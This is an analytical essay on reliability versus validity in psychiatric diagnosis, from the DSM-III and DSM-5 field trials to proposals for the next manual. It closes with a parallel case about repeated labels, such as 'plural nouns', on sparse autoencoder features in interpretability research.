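Variation between interviews, I, counts as agreement when both clinicians rate the same interview and as error when they rate separate ones. By this reading of the axis I kappas, I makes up about 12 per cent of the total variance (0.78 − 0.66), and R, the variation in clinicians' own judgement, makes up about 22 per cent (1 − 0.78). These estimates are rough because the two kappas come from different patients, but they suggest that, even with the new criteria, clinicians' judgement caused more disagreement than differences between interviews did.

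A kappa of 0.78 from joint interviews is therefore no better than a kappa of 0.66 from separate ones, at least in this trial. Similarly, when two people label a feature from the same 40 passages, as joint interviewers rate the same interview, their agreement is no evidence that they would choose the same label from a new set of passages.

Sharing the evidence does not guarantee agreement either. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that language models had written to invented mental health messages. Although all three read the same texts and used the same calibrated scoring guide, their intraclass correlations for the eight qualities they rated were only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most over replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews afterwards, they described different philosophies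 of care. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. Clinicians have plenty of room for such differences when they score how good a reply is, and probably less when they apply a rule that requires three symptoms out of 13.

### Were the gains real?

Kirk and Kutchins argued that the developers of DSM-III had greatly overstated their success. They pointed out that six of the 13 axis I kappas for children in the first phase of the trials were a perfect 1.0, but each of the six came from four patients or fewer, and three came from a single patient. They also objected that the trials measured agreement on broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one, they counted as agreeing, because both had chosen a personality disorder.

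Kirk and Kutchins's main objection is that nobody had compared DSM-III directly with an earlier edition. So they compared the new kappas with the old ones, and found wide, overlapping ranges. They also cite a 1992 study of the revised manual, DSM-III-R, in which carefully trained interviewers used a scripted interview with 592 people at seven sites. The average kappa was 0.61 for psychiatric patients and 0.37 for non-patients. They concluded that the reliability problem was much the same as it had been 30 years earlier.

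The objections to the trials are sound, but the conclusion is too strong. The comparison between 0.61 and the older mean of 0.52 has the same fault that Kirk and Kutchins found in the developers' claims, because the studies differed in their patients, categories and interviews. The 0.37 is also hard to interpret, because each disorder is rare among people who are not patients, and kappa is unstable for rare categories. The evidence is compatible with a moderate improvement or with very little. A trial in which clinicians diagnosed comparable patients with both manuals could have shown which was true.

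Spitzer was still defending the results three decades later. In the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012) cite the 0.66 from separate interviews as proof that clinicians in ordinary practice can reach a kappa of at least 0.6. In a reply printed with the letter, the researchers then testing DSM-5 disagreed, pointing out that the DSM-III clinicians had chosen their own patients and that the organisers had trusted them to work independently and report every result. Both practices tend to inflate kappa. Only three diagnoses seemed to have 25 or more cases, and their kappas ranged from 0.54 to 0.65.

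### The DSM-5 field trials

The DSM-5 trials used only separate interviews, as *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes. At 11 academic centres, 2,246 patients had a first diagnostic interview, and more than 86 per cent of them had a second, between four hours and two weeks later. The researchers chose this interval so that the second diagnosis would be independent of the first but few patients would recover or fall ill in between. Each patient saw two randomly chosen clinicians, who had not met the patient before and did not know each other's diagnosis. After about four hours of training, the clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a checklist of the criteria.

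To estimate kappa precisely for a disorder that affects only 5 per cent of a clinic's patients, the researchers would have needed a simple random sample of 560 people. They instead oversampled patients who were likely to have the disorders under test, then weighted the results to match each clinic's population.

Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, obtained precise enough kappas for 23 diagnoses, counting those for adults and children separately. Five were 0.60 or higher, nine were between 0.40 and 0.59, six were between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were below 0.20. These are some of the results for adults:

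| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95 per cent interval | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 2 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 2 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 4 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 1 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 2 |

Kappa in these trials is the probability that the second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first has made it, minus the probability that the second makes it when the first has not. At the Houston site, kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for major depression. Given how common each diagnosis was there, a patient whom the first clinician diagnosed with PTSD had about an 82 per cent chance of getting the same diagnosis from the second, compared with 13 per cent for other patients. For major depression, the chances were 52 and 27 per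 cent. Both results came from the same site and the same pool of clinicians, so general carelessness can't explain the low figure for depression.

Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients having several disorders at once. Suppose a patient qualifies for PTSD, major depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician may record all four, while another decides that PTSD accounts for every symptom and records only that, so they disagree on the other three. DSM-III had largely prevented this with exclusion rules that ranked disorders, so that schizophrenia or major depression overrode generalised anxiety in the same patient. Clinicians using it therefore agreed more partly because they were not allowed to record diagnoses they might have disagreed about. Later editions dropped many of these rules because they discarded useful clinical information.

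The wording of the criteria seems to explain less. DSM-5 kept the DSM-IV criteria for major depression. For generalised anxiety, the researchers analysed their data under both the old and the proposed criteria, and kappa hardly changed. Agreement can also be much higher when all interviewers ask the same questions. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, interviewed 60 people twice with a computer-guided script and found kappas of 0.77 for DSM-5 major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety. These are much higher than the field trial figures, though not directly comparable, because the study was small and covered diagnoses at any time in a person's life.

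The field trials left out such scripts because clinicians rarely use them in routine care. William Narrow, then associate director of research at the American Psychiatric Association, told *Psychiatric News* that the trials were meant to "reduce or eliminate other features that would artificially increase reliability". Leaving the scripts out was a reasonable choice for a manual that ordinary clinicians would use. It also means the fall from 0.66 to figures such as 0.28 is poor evidence that diagnosis had got worse.

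### How much agreement is enough

In January 2012, before the results came out, Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 team published a scale for judging them. According to Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, the team said a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". The team considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. It defended the scale by citing kappas from separate examinations elsewhere in medicine: 0.36 to 0.60 for anaemia judged from the eyelids, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings in pelvic examinations.

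Spitzer and his co-authors objected that the skin study's own researchers had called its reliability poor. A commentary in *Psychiatric Times* complained that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would take psychiatry back more than 30 years, to the days of DSM-II. Kraemer's team replied that such values might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a little random error can hide a weak signal. That is a fair point about rare disorders, but it doesn't excuse the result for major depression, which clinicians diagnosed in 19 to 37 per cent of patients at the four adult sites.

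By the time the results appeared, the team had renamed the 0.2 to 0.4 band "questionable", and Regier and colleagues concluded that most of the diagnoses they had adequately tested had good to very good reliability. That verdict depended heavily on the choice of scale, as it had in 1974. Of the 23 diagnoses, only major neurocognitive disorder (the new name for dementia), at 0.78, would have met the DSM-III threshold of 0.7 for good agreement.

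The philosopher Rachel Cooper (2014), in *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, argues against any single threshold for kappa. Researchers who need every subject in a study to have the same disorder should demand a high kappa. A marriage counsellor who gives all clients the same talking therapy can tolerate a low one, because a different diagnosis would not change the treatment. This seems right, and it means that whoever uses a category must work out the consequences of a wrong answer.

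Cooper suggests routine second or even third opinions where a mistake could do harm and better criteria don't help. Using the standard formula for averaging independent raters as a rough guide, three opinions would raise the reliability for major depression from 0.28 to about 0.54, and it would take six to reach 0.7.

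## What agreement cost psychiatry: reification and the dispute over validity

Nancy Andreasen, who had served on the task force that produced DSM-III, wrote in *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (2006) that "validity has been sacrificed to achieve reliability". Many critics of the manual agree, but some parts of this charge have much better support than others. The wish for agreement did make some criteria less accurate, and funders, journals and regulators did treat the new categories as more firmly established than they were. It is much harder to show that psychiatry gave up a more valid system, because it never had one.

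### Criteria that are easy to agree on

A committee that wants clinicians to agree will prefer signs that anyone can count or time. Steven Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, gives the example of schizophrenia. DSM-III required six months of continuous illness. No evidence favoured six months over any other period, but a fixed period avoided the disagreement that a word such as "chronic" would have caused. The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10) requires only one month of symptoms. A patient who has been ill for three months may therefore be diagnosed with schizophrenia under ICD-10 but not under DSM-III, although clinicians who use the same manual will agree.

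Replacing a vague word with an arbitrary cutoff can give the impression that somebody knows where a category's boundary lies, though it does not make the category less valid.

Jerome Wakefield made a more serious criticism in *Disorder as Harmful Dysfunction* (1992), arguing that the strategies for raising reliability had made specific criteria in DSM-III-R invalid. On Wakefield's account, a person has a disorder when some mental mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure causes harm. Clinicians can't observe such a failure directly and would often disagree about it. The manual therefore relied on things easier to establish, such as whether someone's distress or disability goes beyond what one would expect in the circumstances. Many of the criteria for individual disorders didn't even take the circumstances into account.

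Conduct disorder, an example Wakefield has often used, shows the problem. Under DSM-III-R, a child qualified by showing at least three of 13 kinds of behaviour over six months, including repeated theft, frequent truancy and running away overnight at least twice. Suppose a boy keeps running away from a violent father, misses school while he is gone and steals food. Any two clinicians who know these facts will agree that he meets the criteria, but there may be nothing wrong with his mind. A rule that excluded reasonable reactions to a child's home would exclude him, but clinicians would disagree more because they would have to judge what is reasonable. DSM-III-R did make one such exception, for lies told to avoid physical or sexual abuse.

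Putting the context back would make the criteria more accurate but harder to apply consistently. We cannot infer from the example how many children were misdiagnosed, since a sensible clinician could always decline to make the diagnosis.

Psychometricians had known for decades that the two goals can conflict. Jane Loevinger described the attenuation paradox in 1954: beyond a certain point, making a test more reliable can make it less valid. Imagine six patients whose depression ranges in severity from 0 to 5, and two questionnaires with five yes-or-no questions each. In the first questionnaire, every question asks about a different level of severity, from occasional low mood to being unable to get out of bed. In the second, all five questions ask about the same middling level in slightly different words. If everyone answers accurately, the scores are:

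| True severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second questionnaire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Researchers often estimate a questionnaire's reliability from how closely its questions agree with one another. By that measure, the second questionnaire is more reliable, because any two of its questions have a correlation of 1, compared with an average of 0.49 in the first. But its total score can only sort patients into two groups, so its correlation with true severity is 0.88, compared with 1 for the first questionnaire.

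A committee that kept only the symptoms that always occur together would lose information in the same way. The DSM committees did not go that far, and their criteria for major depression arguably err in the other direction. The diagnosis requires five of nine listed symptoms, so two patients with it may share only one, as Hyman points out. The paradox proves that higher reliability can reduce validity, but it is not evidence that this happened in DSM-III.

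### How categories became facts

Hyman's main concern is reification, which is treating a category made for convenience as a thing known to exist. Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funds much of the psychiatric research in the United States, from 1996 to 2001 and saw how the manual affected that research.

Most investigators understood that the diagnoses in DSM-IV were provisional. But grant reviewers almost always required DSM criteria, and journal editors generally did too. Reviewers often judged even animal experiments by how closely the animals' condition resembled a DSM disorder. Hyman calls the result "an unintended epistemic prison". Researchers gathered data on the existing categories, and those data could seldom show whether other categories would work better.

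The clearest case of diagnostic criteria holding up research is schizophrenia. Existing drugs can reduce hallucinations and delusions, but they barely help with the poor working memory and other cognitive problems that keep many patients disabled. By the late 1990s scientists had useful leads for treating these cognitive problems, but the DSM-IV criteria did not mention the problems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, said it could not add a new target for treatment on its own because it regarded the criteria as the profession's consensus. NIMH, the FDA, academics and drug companies had to hold a series of special meetings to find a way around this.

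Hyman also thinks DSM diagnoses may have doomed several genetic studies in the 1990s. Many research groups had funding to record only what a DSM diagnosis required, so they could not regroup their subjects by other traits when the original groups yielded no results. But Hyman acknowledges that the genetic methods of the time were inadequate anyway, so we can't tell how much difference better categories would have made.

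DSM-III included warnings meant to prevent reification. As Andreasen recalls, its introduction said that most of the criteria were based on clinical judgement and had not yet been fully validated. It described the manual as "one still frame" in a continuing effort to understand mental disorders. Hyman doubts that such warnings, if anyone reads them, do much good.

According to Andreasen, the manual also changed how clinicians learned their work. The task force saw the criteria as "gatekeepers", the minimum a clinician needed to establish before making a diagnosis. But DSM-III became a textbook, and examiners tested students on its criteria. Students stopped learning about symptoms not on the lists, and clinicians often reduced a patient's history to a checklist.

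Andreasen's part in writing the manual gives this account some weight, but the essay contains no measurements of how clinicians interviewed patients before and after 1980. It also describes how psychoanalysts in earlier decades had neglected careful observation of symptoms. Practice may plausibly have declined from the standards of a few unusual hospitals, but the claim that it declined across American psychiatry needs better evidence.

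Kenneth Kendler (2017), in *DSM disorders and their criteria*, traces these habits to a confusion about what criteria are. Criteria can be indexical, meaning fallible signs of a disorder, as a fever is a sign of infection. Or people can take them to be constitutive, so that having the disorder just means meeting the criteria. On the constitutive view, a diagnosis that correctly applies the criteria can't be wrong. Someone with five milder symptoms of depression has major depression by definition, while someone with four severe ones doesn't.

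Kendler rejects this view. DSM-III drew its criteria from a larger pool of possible symptoms, and later committees revised them, which makes sense only if the old criteria could have been wrong. Studies also suggest that symptoms left off the list for major depression perform about as well as those on it.

Kendler attributes the constitutive view to the manual's official status, its success and the lack of any known biology that could correct it. None of these results directly from clinicians agreeing with one another. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003), Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky similarly observe that any diagnosis tends to become reified once it is in general use, and give Gulf War syndrome as an example. But they think a precise official definition encourages this.

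### The Robins and Guze validators

The psychiatrists who developed the first operational criteria expected further research to test them. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, of the Washington University group, published a method for establishing that a diagnosis is valid. It used five kinds of evidence, later called validators:

- **Clinical description:** what typical patients are like, including their symptoms.
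- **Laboratory studies:** physical or psychological tests that distinguish the patients.
- **Delimitation from other disorders:** rules that exclude patients who have something else.
- **Follow-up studies:** whether patients keep the diagnosis and have similar outcomes.
- **Family studies:** whether the disorder is more common among patients' relatives.

Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia. According to Miriam Solomon's *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* (2022), they found that patients with a poor prognosis were more likely to have close relatives with schizophrenia, while those with a good prognosis were more likely to have relatives with mood disorders. They concluded that "good prognosis schizophrenia" was a different illness. There were many exceptions. Some patients with a supposedly good prognosis did badly, and some had relatives with schizophrenia, but Robins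 and Guze expected better criteria to reduce the number of such cases.

Kendell and Jablensky point out an overlooked explanation, which is that the two conditions may shade into each other. If they do, patients near the middle will have mixed outcomes and mixed family histories however carefully anyone writes the criteria. The family studies therefore showed that the diagnoses carried information about relatives, but not that a boundary separated two illnesses.

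Different validators can also favour different boundaries. Antonio Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, recounts a case from a 1990 article by Kendler about two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. The subtypes proposed by Ming Tsuang and George Winokur were more reliable and did better in follow-up assessments. Those in the ninth edition of the *International Classification of Diseases* were more stable over the long term and ran more strongly in families. A committee that chose the first set for its reliability would give up some evidence of validity, which is what critics complain about. But it would also gain some, because the first set did better in follow-up assessments.

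Schizophrenia as a whole raises the same difficulty. According to Kendell and Jablensky, the DSM-IV definition predicts outcome particularly well, largely because it already requires some chronicity. A much broader definition, which includes related conditions, is better at picking out something heritable. A clinician advising a patient about the future and a geneticist looking for genes could reasonably prefer different definitions.

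By 1990 Kendler had concluded that committees would sometimes have to settle such conflicts with value judgements. The American Psychiatric Association now lists 11 validators and marks six as high priority, but Solomon notes that it has published no justification for these priorities. The priorities would not settle the dispute over subtypes anyway, because family history, diagnostic stability and course of illness are all high priority.

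Researchers did a great deal of work to test psychiatric diagnoses after DSM-III, but the evidence did not converge. Solomon finds evidence on all 11 validators for major depression, for example. However, genes associated with schizophrenia are also associated with bipolar disorder and autism, and the same treatments often help people with different diagnoses. This is a larger problem than the lack of testing that some critics describe. *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, an article by Ghaemi and Ruffalo in *Psychiatric Times*, recalls that Robert Spitzer defended reliability as a necessary first step towards validity, and argues that the field "largely stopped at that step". Rodríguez Puente does confirm that Robins and Guze's method played little systematic part in the writing of DSM-III.

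### What agreement made possible

Psychiatry could have traded away validity only if its earlier categories had some. The DSM-II categories had not passed Robins and Guze's tests either, and clinicians disagreed about them so much that the tests would have been hard to run. Researchers can't find out whether schizophrenia runs in families if each hospital means something different by the word.

Disagreement over diagnosis also affected treatment. Lithium works for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia, so bipolar patients misdiagnosed with schizophrenia could miss an effective drug. Hyman notes that DSM-III led American psychiatrists to stop diagnosing short-lived illnesses as schizophrenia, and that some patients with these illnesses received a diagnosis of bipolar disorder instead, which made them more likely to try lithium. Clinical trials also need consistent diagnoses. If a drug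 helps an extra 40 in every 100 people who have a disorder, but half of those in the trial don't have it and get no benefit, the drug will seem to help only an extra 20 in 100.

The major categories capture something real. A person whose brother or sister has schizophrenia has about a 9 per cent risk of developing it, compared with 1 per cent in the general population. Hyman argues that such patterns would be difficult to explain if the DSM-III task force had simply invented the disorders. But the patterns don't show that the categories' boundaries are in the right places.

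Kendell and Jablensky propose separating validity from utility. In their view, a category defined by its symptoms is valid only if a natural boundary, or "zone of rarity", into which few people fall, separates it from neighbouring conditions and from health. A category defined by something more fundamental is valid if that feature clearly distinguishes it, as an extra chromosome 21 distinguishes Down's syndrome. Most psychiatric diagnoses had not met this standard by 2003, largely because nobody had done the necessary studies. Solomon reports that researchers have since failed to find the zones of rarity they expected.

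A diagnosis has utility if it gives worthwhile information about a patient's prognosis or likely response to treatment, or leads to testable predictions about causes. Utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. Kendell and Jablensky write that schizophrenia may be an invaluable concept for a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer or a scientist studying the genetics of psychosis. Most clinical trials and epidemiological surveys can use a precisely defined syndrome whether or not it has a natural boundary. Research into causes may need to group patients quite differently, so Kendell and Jablensky object to journals and funders insisting on the official definitions.

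Their standard of validity is very strict. Blood pressure varies continuously, so no natural boundary separates high blood pressure from health, yet doctors have good reasons to treat it. Hyman uses the same example to illustrate a well-founded threshold. Researchers followed patients for years and measured how the risk of heart disease rose with blood pressure, which gave doctors a basis for deciding when to intervene. The lack of a natural boundary is therefore a serious objection to calling a disorder a discrete disease, but a much weaker objection to using the category.

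A bolder defence of the manual draws on instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are tools for prediction and we need not believe in the unobservable things they mention. In a 2022 article, Kendler suggested treating psychiatric diagnoses this way and asking whether they predict what we want them to instead of whether they are true. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab replied in *Antirealism Will Not Save the DSM From Empirical Inadequacy*, a post on the site Psychiatry at the Margins.

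Aftab's objection depends on what the manual asserts. DSM-5-TR, the current edition, explicitly denies that each disorder is a completely discrete entity. If it asserts only that certain symptoms form recognisable clusters, which differ in features such as course and genetics, it mentions hardly any unobservable things for an instrumentalist to doubt. If it does assume discrete disorders behind the symptoms, the evidence is against them, and calling them tools doesn't change that. An instrumentalist about quarks can at least point out that observations fit the theory extremely well, but nobody can claim the same for histrionic personality disorder. The objection seems right, though a diagnosis can still be useful; someone has to show what it is useful for.

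### Rival systems with rival standards

Dissatisfaction with the manual has led to several alternatives. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then NIMH's director, said the manual's weakness was "its lack of validity", according to *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications*. NIMH was already developing the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework that groups people for research by their behaviour and biology instead of by diagnosis. That May, *Psychiatric News* reported a joint statement in which NIMH and the American Psychiatric Association called RDoC and DSM-5 "complementary, not competing".

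The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) uses statistics on which symptoms occur together to arrange symptoms into dimensions, from narrow symptoms and traits up to broad tendencies. A third approach treats a disorder as a network of symptoms that cause one another. Nicholas Zautra (2024) argues in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* that each of these alternatives, like the DSM, has its own standard of validity.

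| System | What a disorder is | What supports its validity |
|---|---|---|
| DSM | A distinct syndrome | Course, family history, response to treatment and other validators |
| HiTOP | A high position on one or more dimensions | A statistical model that fits the way symptoms vary together |
| Symptom networks | Symptoms that keep one another going | Successful tests of a theory about how they do so |
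| RDoC | A disturbance in systems such as cognition or motivation | Links to brain circuits and other biology |

If a woman has low mood, constant worry and insomnia, a clinician who uses the DSM may diagnose both major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. A HiTOP researcher would give her a high score on a single "internalising" dimension that covers both. A network researcher might suspect that worry keeps her awake, lack of sleep makes her tired, and tiredness lowers her mood. An RDoC researcher would measure her behaviour and brain activity before deciding which other patients to group her with.

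These researchers would also reject one another's evidence. HiTOP's supporters regard the DSM categories as poor summaries of how symptoms vary. Network researchers reply that a dimension may fit the data without causing anything. Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that HiTOP concentrates on symptoms at a single point in time and neglects the course of an illness, which they consider more informative. Zautra concludes that the camps mean different things by validity, and that no single validation process can cover them all.

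There may still be a way to compare these systems. Zautra also finds that both HiTOP and RDoC eventually return to some of Robins and Guze's original tests, such as prognosis and response to treatment. Researchers could describe the same group of patients in all four ways and see which description best predicts who recovers and who responds to a drug. Zautra recommends something close to this, using shared standards of utility to compare systems provisionally. This would give clinicians a reason to prefer one system to another, but it would not settle what depression is, because a network and a dimension might predict recovery equally well.

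### Plans for the next manual

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of the DSM. The main one, *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026), proposes renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and updating it online, probably every year. WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, reported at the time that the association had set no strict timeline. By May, *Psychiatric News* was treating the new name as settled.

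The committee accepts much of the criticism. Oquendo and colleagues call the complaint about validity "valid", but conclude that no replacement is ready to use yet and that clinicians need workable categories in the meantime. One of their ideas for preventing reification is to record symptoms such as anxiety separately from the diagnoses, as a reminder that many problems cross diagnostic boundaries.

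Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of DSM*, suggest how this might work. A full assessment would cover the patient's circumstances, biological findings, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. A clinician with limited information could diagnose a broad category such as psychosis and leave the specific disorder open. This would probably improve agreement because a broad diagnosis asserts less. Two clinicians who disagree about whether a patient has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder may still agree that the patient is psychotic. Asserting less seems sensible when the evidence doesn't support a finer distinction.

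The biological part would be nearly empty at first. In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), a review of all five papers, Aftab reports the committee's view that no biological marker is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except in Alzheimer's disease.

The association has also tended to remove the best-understood disorders from the manual. When researchers found the genetic basis of Rett syndrome, the association took the disorder out of the DSM, and some American insurers then stopped paying for treatment of its psychiatric symptoms. Psychiatry's remaining diagnoses look less valid partly because disorders with known causes often pass to other specialties. Oquendo and colleagues want to end this practice.

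*Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (*Psychiatric Times*, 2026) objects that a new structure and more information about each patient will not resolve whether the diagnoses are valid. Aftab makes the more practical criticism that the manual presents all its diagnoses as if they had equal support. Schizophrenia, for example, has far more evidence behind it than disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for severely irritable children. Aftab also criticizes the manual for not explaining its thresholds. Spitzer reportedly said that the committee required five symptoms for depression because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

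Aftab wants the manual to explain such choices and to summarise how well clinicians agree on each diagnosis, what it predicts and how stable it is. The entry for major depression would then have to report how poorly clinicians agreed on it in the DSM-5 field trials.

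## One label for 101 features: the "plural nouns" case

Many features can share a label, just as many patients can share a diagnosis, although labels look more specific because researchers write one for each feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand. The set contained only 235 different labels, and 101 of the features had the label "plural nouns".

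### Where the labels came from

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) studies which features two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, use for particular tasks. Several tasks tested subject-verb agreement. For example, the researchers gave a model the phrases "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how strongly it preferred "is" to "are". They then estimated how much this preference would change if one feature took the value it has on the other phrase. They kept the features with large effects and labelled each one by what it is active on or what it makes the model predict. The set therefore mixes content labels, such as "plural nouns", with role labels, such as "promotes plural verbs".

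These are some of the most common labels in McCann's count. A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 5.

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 |
| plural inanimate nouns | 19 | 9 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |

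McCann's abstract describes the 101 features as spanning 18 layers, but the paper's own table counts sites, and one layer can contain several.

### How far a label narrows the search

McCann measures the loss in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to pick out the right one. That is 6.66 bits for a "plural nouns" feature and none for the 129 features whose labels are unique. To average over all the features, multiply each label's log₂ n by the share of features that have it, and add up the results:

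remaining bits = (n₁/722) × log₂ n₁ + (n₂/722) × log₂ n₂ + … = 2.85

The label supplies the other 6.65 bits, or 70 per cent of the total. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so the labels narrow the search by a factor of about 100 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85).

McCann also reports a mean of 3.07 features per label, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. This figure is 722 divided by 235, an average over labels, so a label that applies to one feature counts as much as "plural nouns". But a feature picked at random is far more likely to come from a large group. To find the average group size from a feature's point of view, we have to count each group once for every feature in it:

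(101² + 36² + 25² + …) / 722

The 15 largest groups alone contribute 14,588 / 722, or 20.2. McCann's other counts constrain the remaining labels tightly enough to put the total at about 22. The average feature therefore shares its label with about 21 others. The figure of seven is lower because it averages logarithms, which gives less weight to the 101-feature "plural nouns" group.

### Why detection scores miss shared labels

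*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines a label's detection score as the share of test passages on which the scorer correctly predicts whether the feature is active. The formula uses only that feature's label and activity, so the score would be the same whether the label fitted no other features or a hundred.

McCann proves formally that two features with the same label must get the same score if they are active on exactly the same passages. McCann calls the result trivial, and it covers the less worrying case, because no content label could distinguish two such features. It is more worrying if two features are active on different passages and their shared label leaves out the difference.

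The "plural nouns" group probably contains such pairs. The annotators added notes to some of its features, including "algebra contexts" for one and "scientific contexts" for another. Suppose, to simplify, that feature A is active only on plural nouns in algebra and feature B only on plural nouns in other scientific writing. A scorer given the label "plural nouns" will correctly accept all of A's algebra passages. But it will also accept any other passage that contains a plural noun, as most English passages do, and these errors will lower A's score.

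So detection scoring can catch some labels that are too broad, but it is much worse at this when the subject is rare. If one feature is active only on quadratic equations and another only on matrices, the label "algebra" will get a high score for both, because randomly chosen passages hardly ever contain any algebra.

One remedy is to test labels on harder passages. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* does this with sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the feature. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which takes its hard passages from particular rival features. It works as follows:

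1. Find the features most often active on the same passages as A. McCann suggests eight.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw pairs of passages, one that activates A but not the neighbour and one that activates the neighbour but not A. McCann suggests four pairs.
3. Show a language model A's label and ask how likely each passage is to activate A.
4. Count the share of pairs in which A's own passage gets the higher probability.

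Suppose B is one of the neighbours, and a pair consists of "both roots are negative" (which activates A) and "the cells divide overnight" (which activates B). The label "plural nouns" fits both passages, so the model can only guess, and A should score about 0.5 over many such pairs. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the model should nearly always choose the passage about roots, and the score should approach 1.

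The formula should count ties as half a point. It currently gives a point only when A's passage gets a strictly higher probability, so a model that answered 0.95 for every passage would give A a score of 0, where McCann expects about 0.5. Ties are likely because language models tend to give round numbers. The score is also undefined for two features that are always active together, since no passage activates only one of them. McCann has not yet tried the method on real features, and acknowledges that the scores will depend on how the neighbours are chosen.

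McCann's less demanding alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to less than 0.01. This seems too crude, because it penalises accurate class names and is easy to evade by rewording. On Neuronpedia, language models have given three features the labels "general plural nouns", "references to plural forms of nouns" and "the plural form of nouns". The penalty would treat these as three unique labels.

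### Is the repetition a fault?

Much of the repetition comes from how Marks and colleagues chose the features. In all four of their agreement tasks, the paired inputs differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, so the method was bound to select features that respond to that difference. Of the 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular and plural forms, and together they cover 307 of the 722 features. The tasks also overlapped, with more than 85 per cent of features shared between sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have…" and sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does…".

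A random sample from the same dictionaries would almost certainly repeat labels less often. Labels supply 81 per cent of the maximum information for Pythia's features but only 62 per cent for Gemma's, and McCann partly concedes the point by attributing the difference mainly to the annotators having labelled more Gemma features in the same conceptual area. McCann still expects labels written by language models to repeat even more, because the models see fewer examples and nobody rewards them for telling features apart. That is plausible, but McCann did not measure it. Measuring it would require a rule for matching different wordings. Even among the human labels, "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels but seem to mean the same thing, and merging them would produce one label covering 41 features.

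McCann's count also leaves out the annotators' notes. These would recover some of the lost information, but only 70 features have one. Even if every note distinguished its feature from all the others, the notes would recover at most about 0.7 of the missing 2.85 bits.

A better defence of the labels is that they are names for classes of features. Marks and colleagues labelled individual features and then grouped them by function, such as detecting whether a noun is plural or promoting a verb form. The code repository for *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes the labels as mainly an aid for drawing diagrams. For that purpose, it is correct to give the same name to features that do the same job.

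Marks and colleagues trained a Pythia-based classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They inspected the 67 features behind the classifier's decisions and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They needed only a name for the class, not a way to tell the 55 features apart, because they removed them all together. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, whereas switching off the same number of random features made almost no difference.

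Several of the 101 "plural nouns" features may also represent the same information at successive stages. Of the 106 labels that apply to more than one feature, 60 appear in more than one layer. McCann rightly argues that features in different layers are distinct objects, but also accepts that a model may represent one concept in several layers for good reason. In that case, the repetition would be a fact about the model that different labels would hide.

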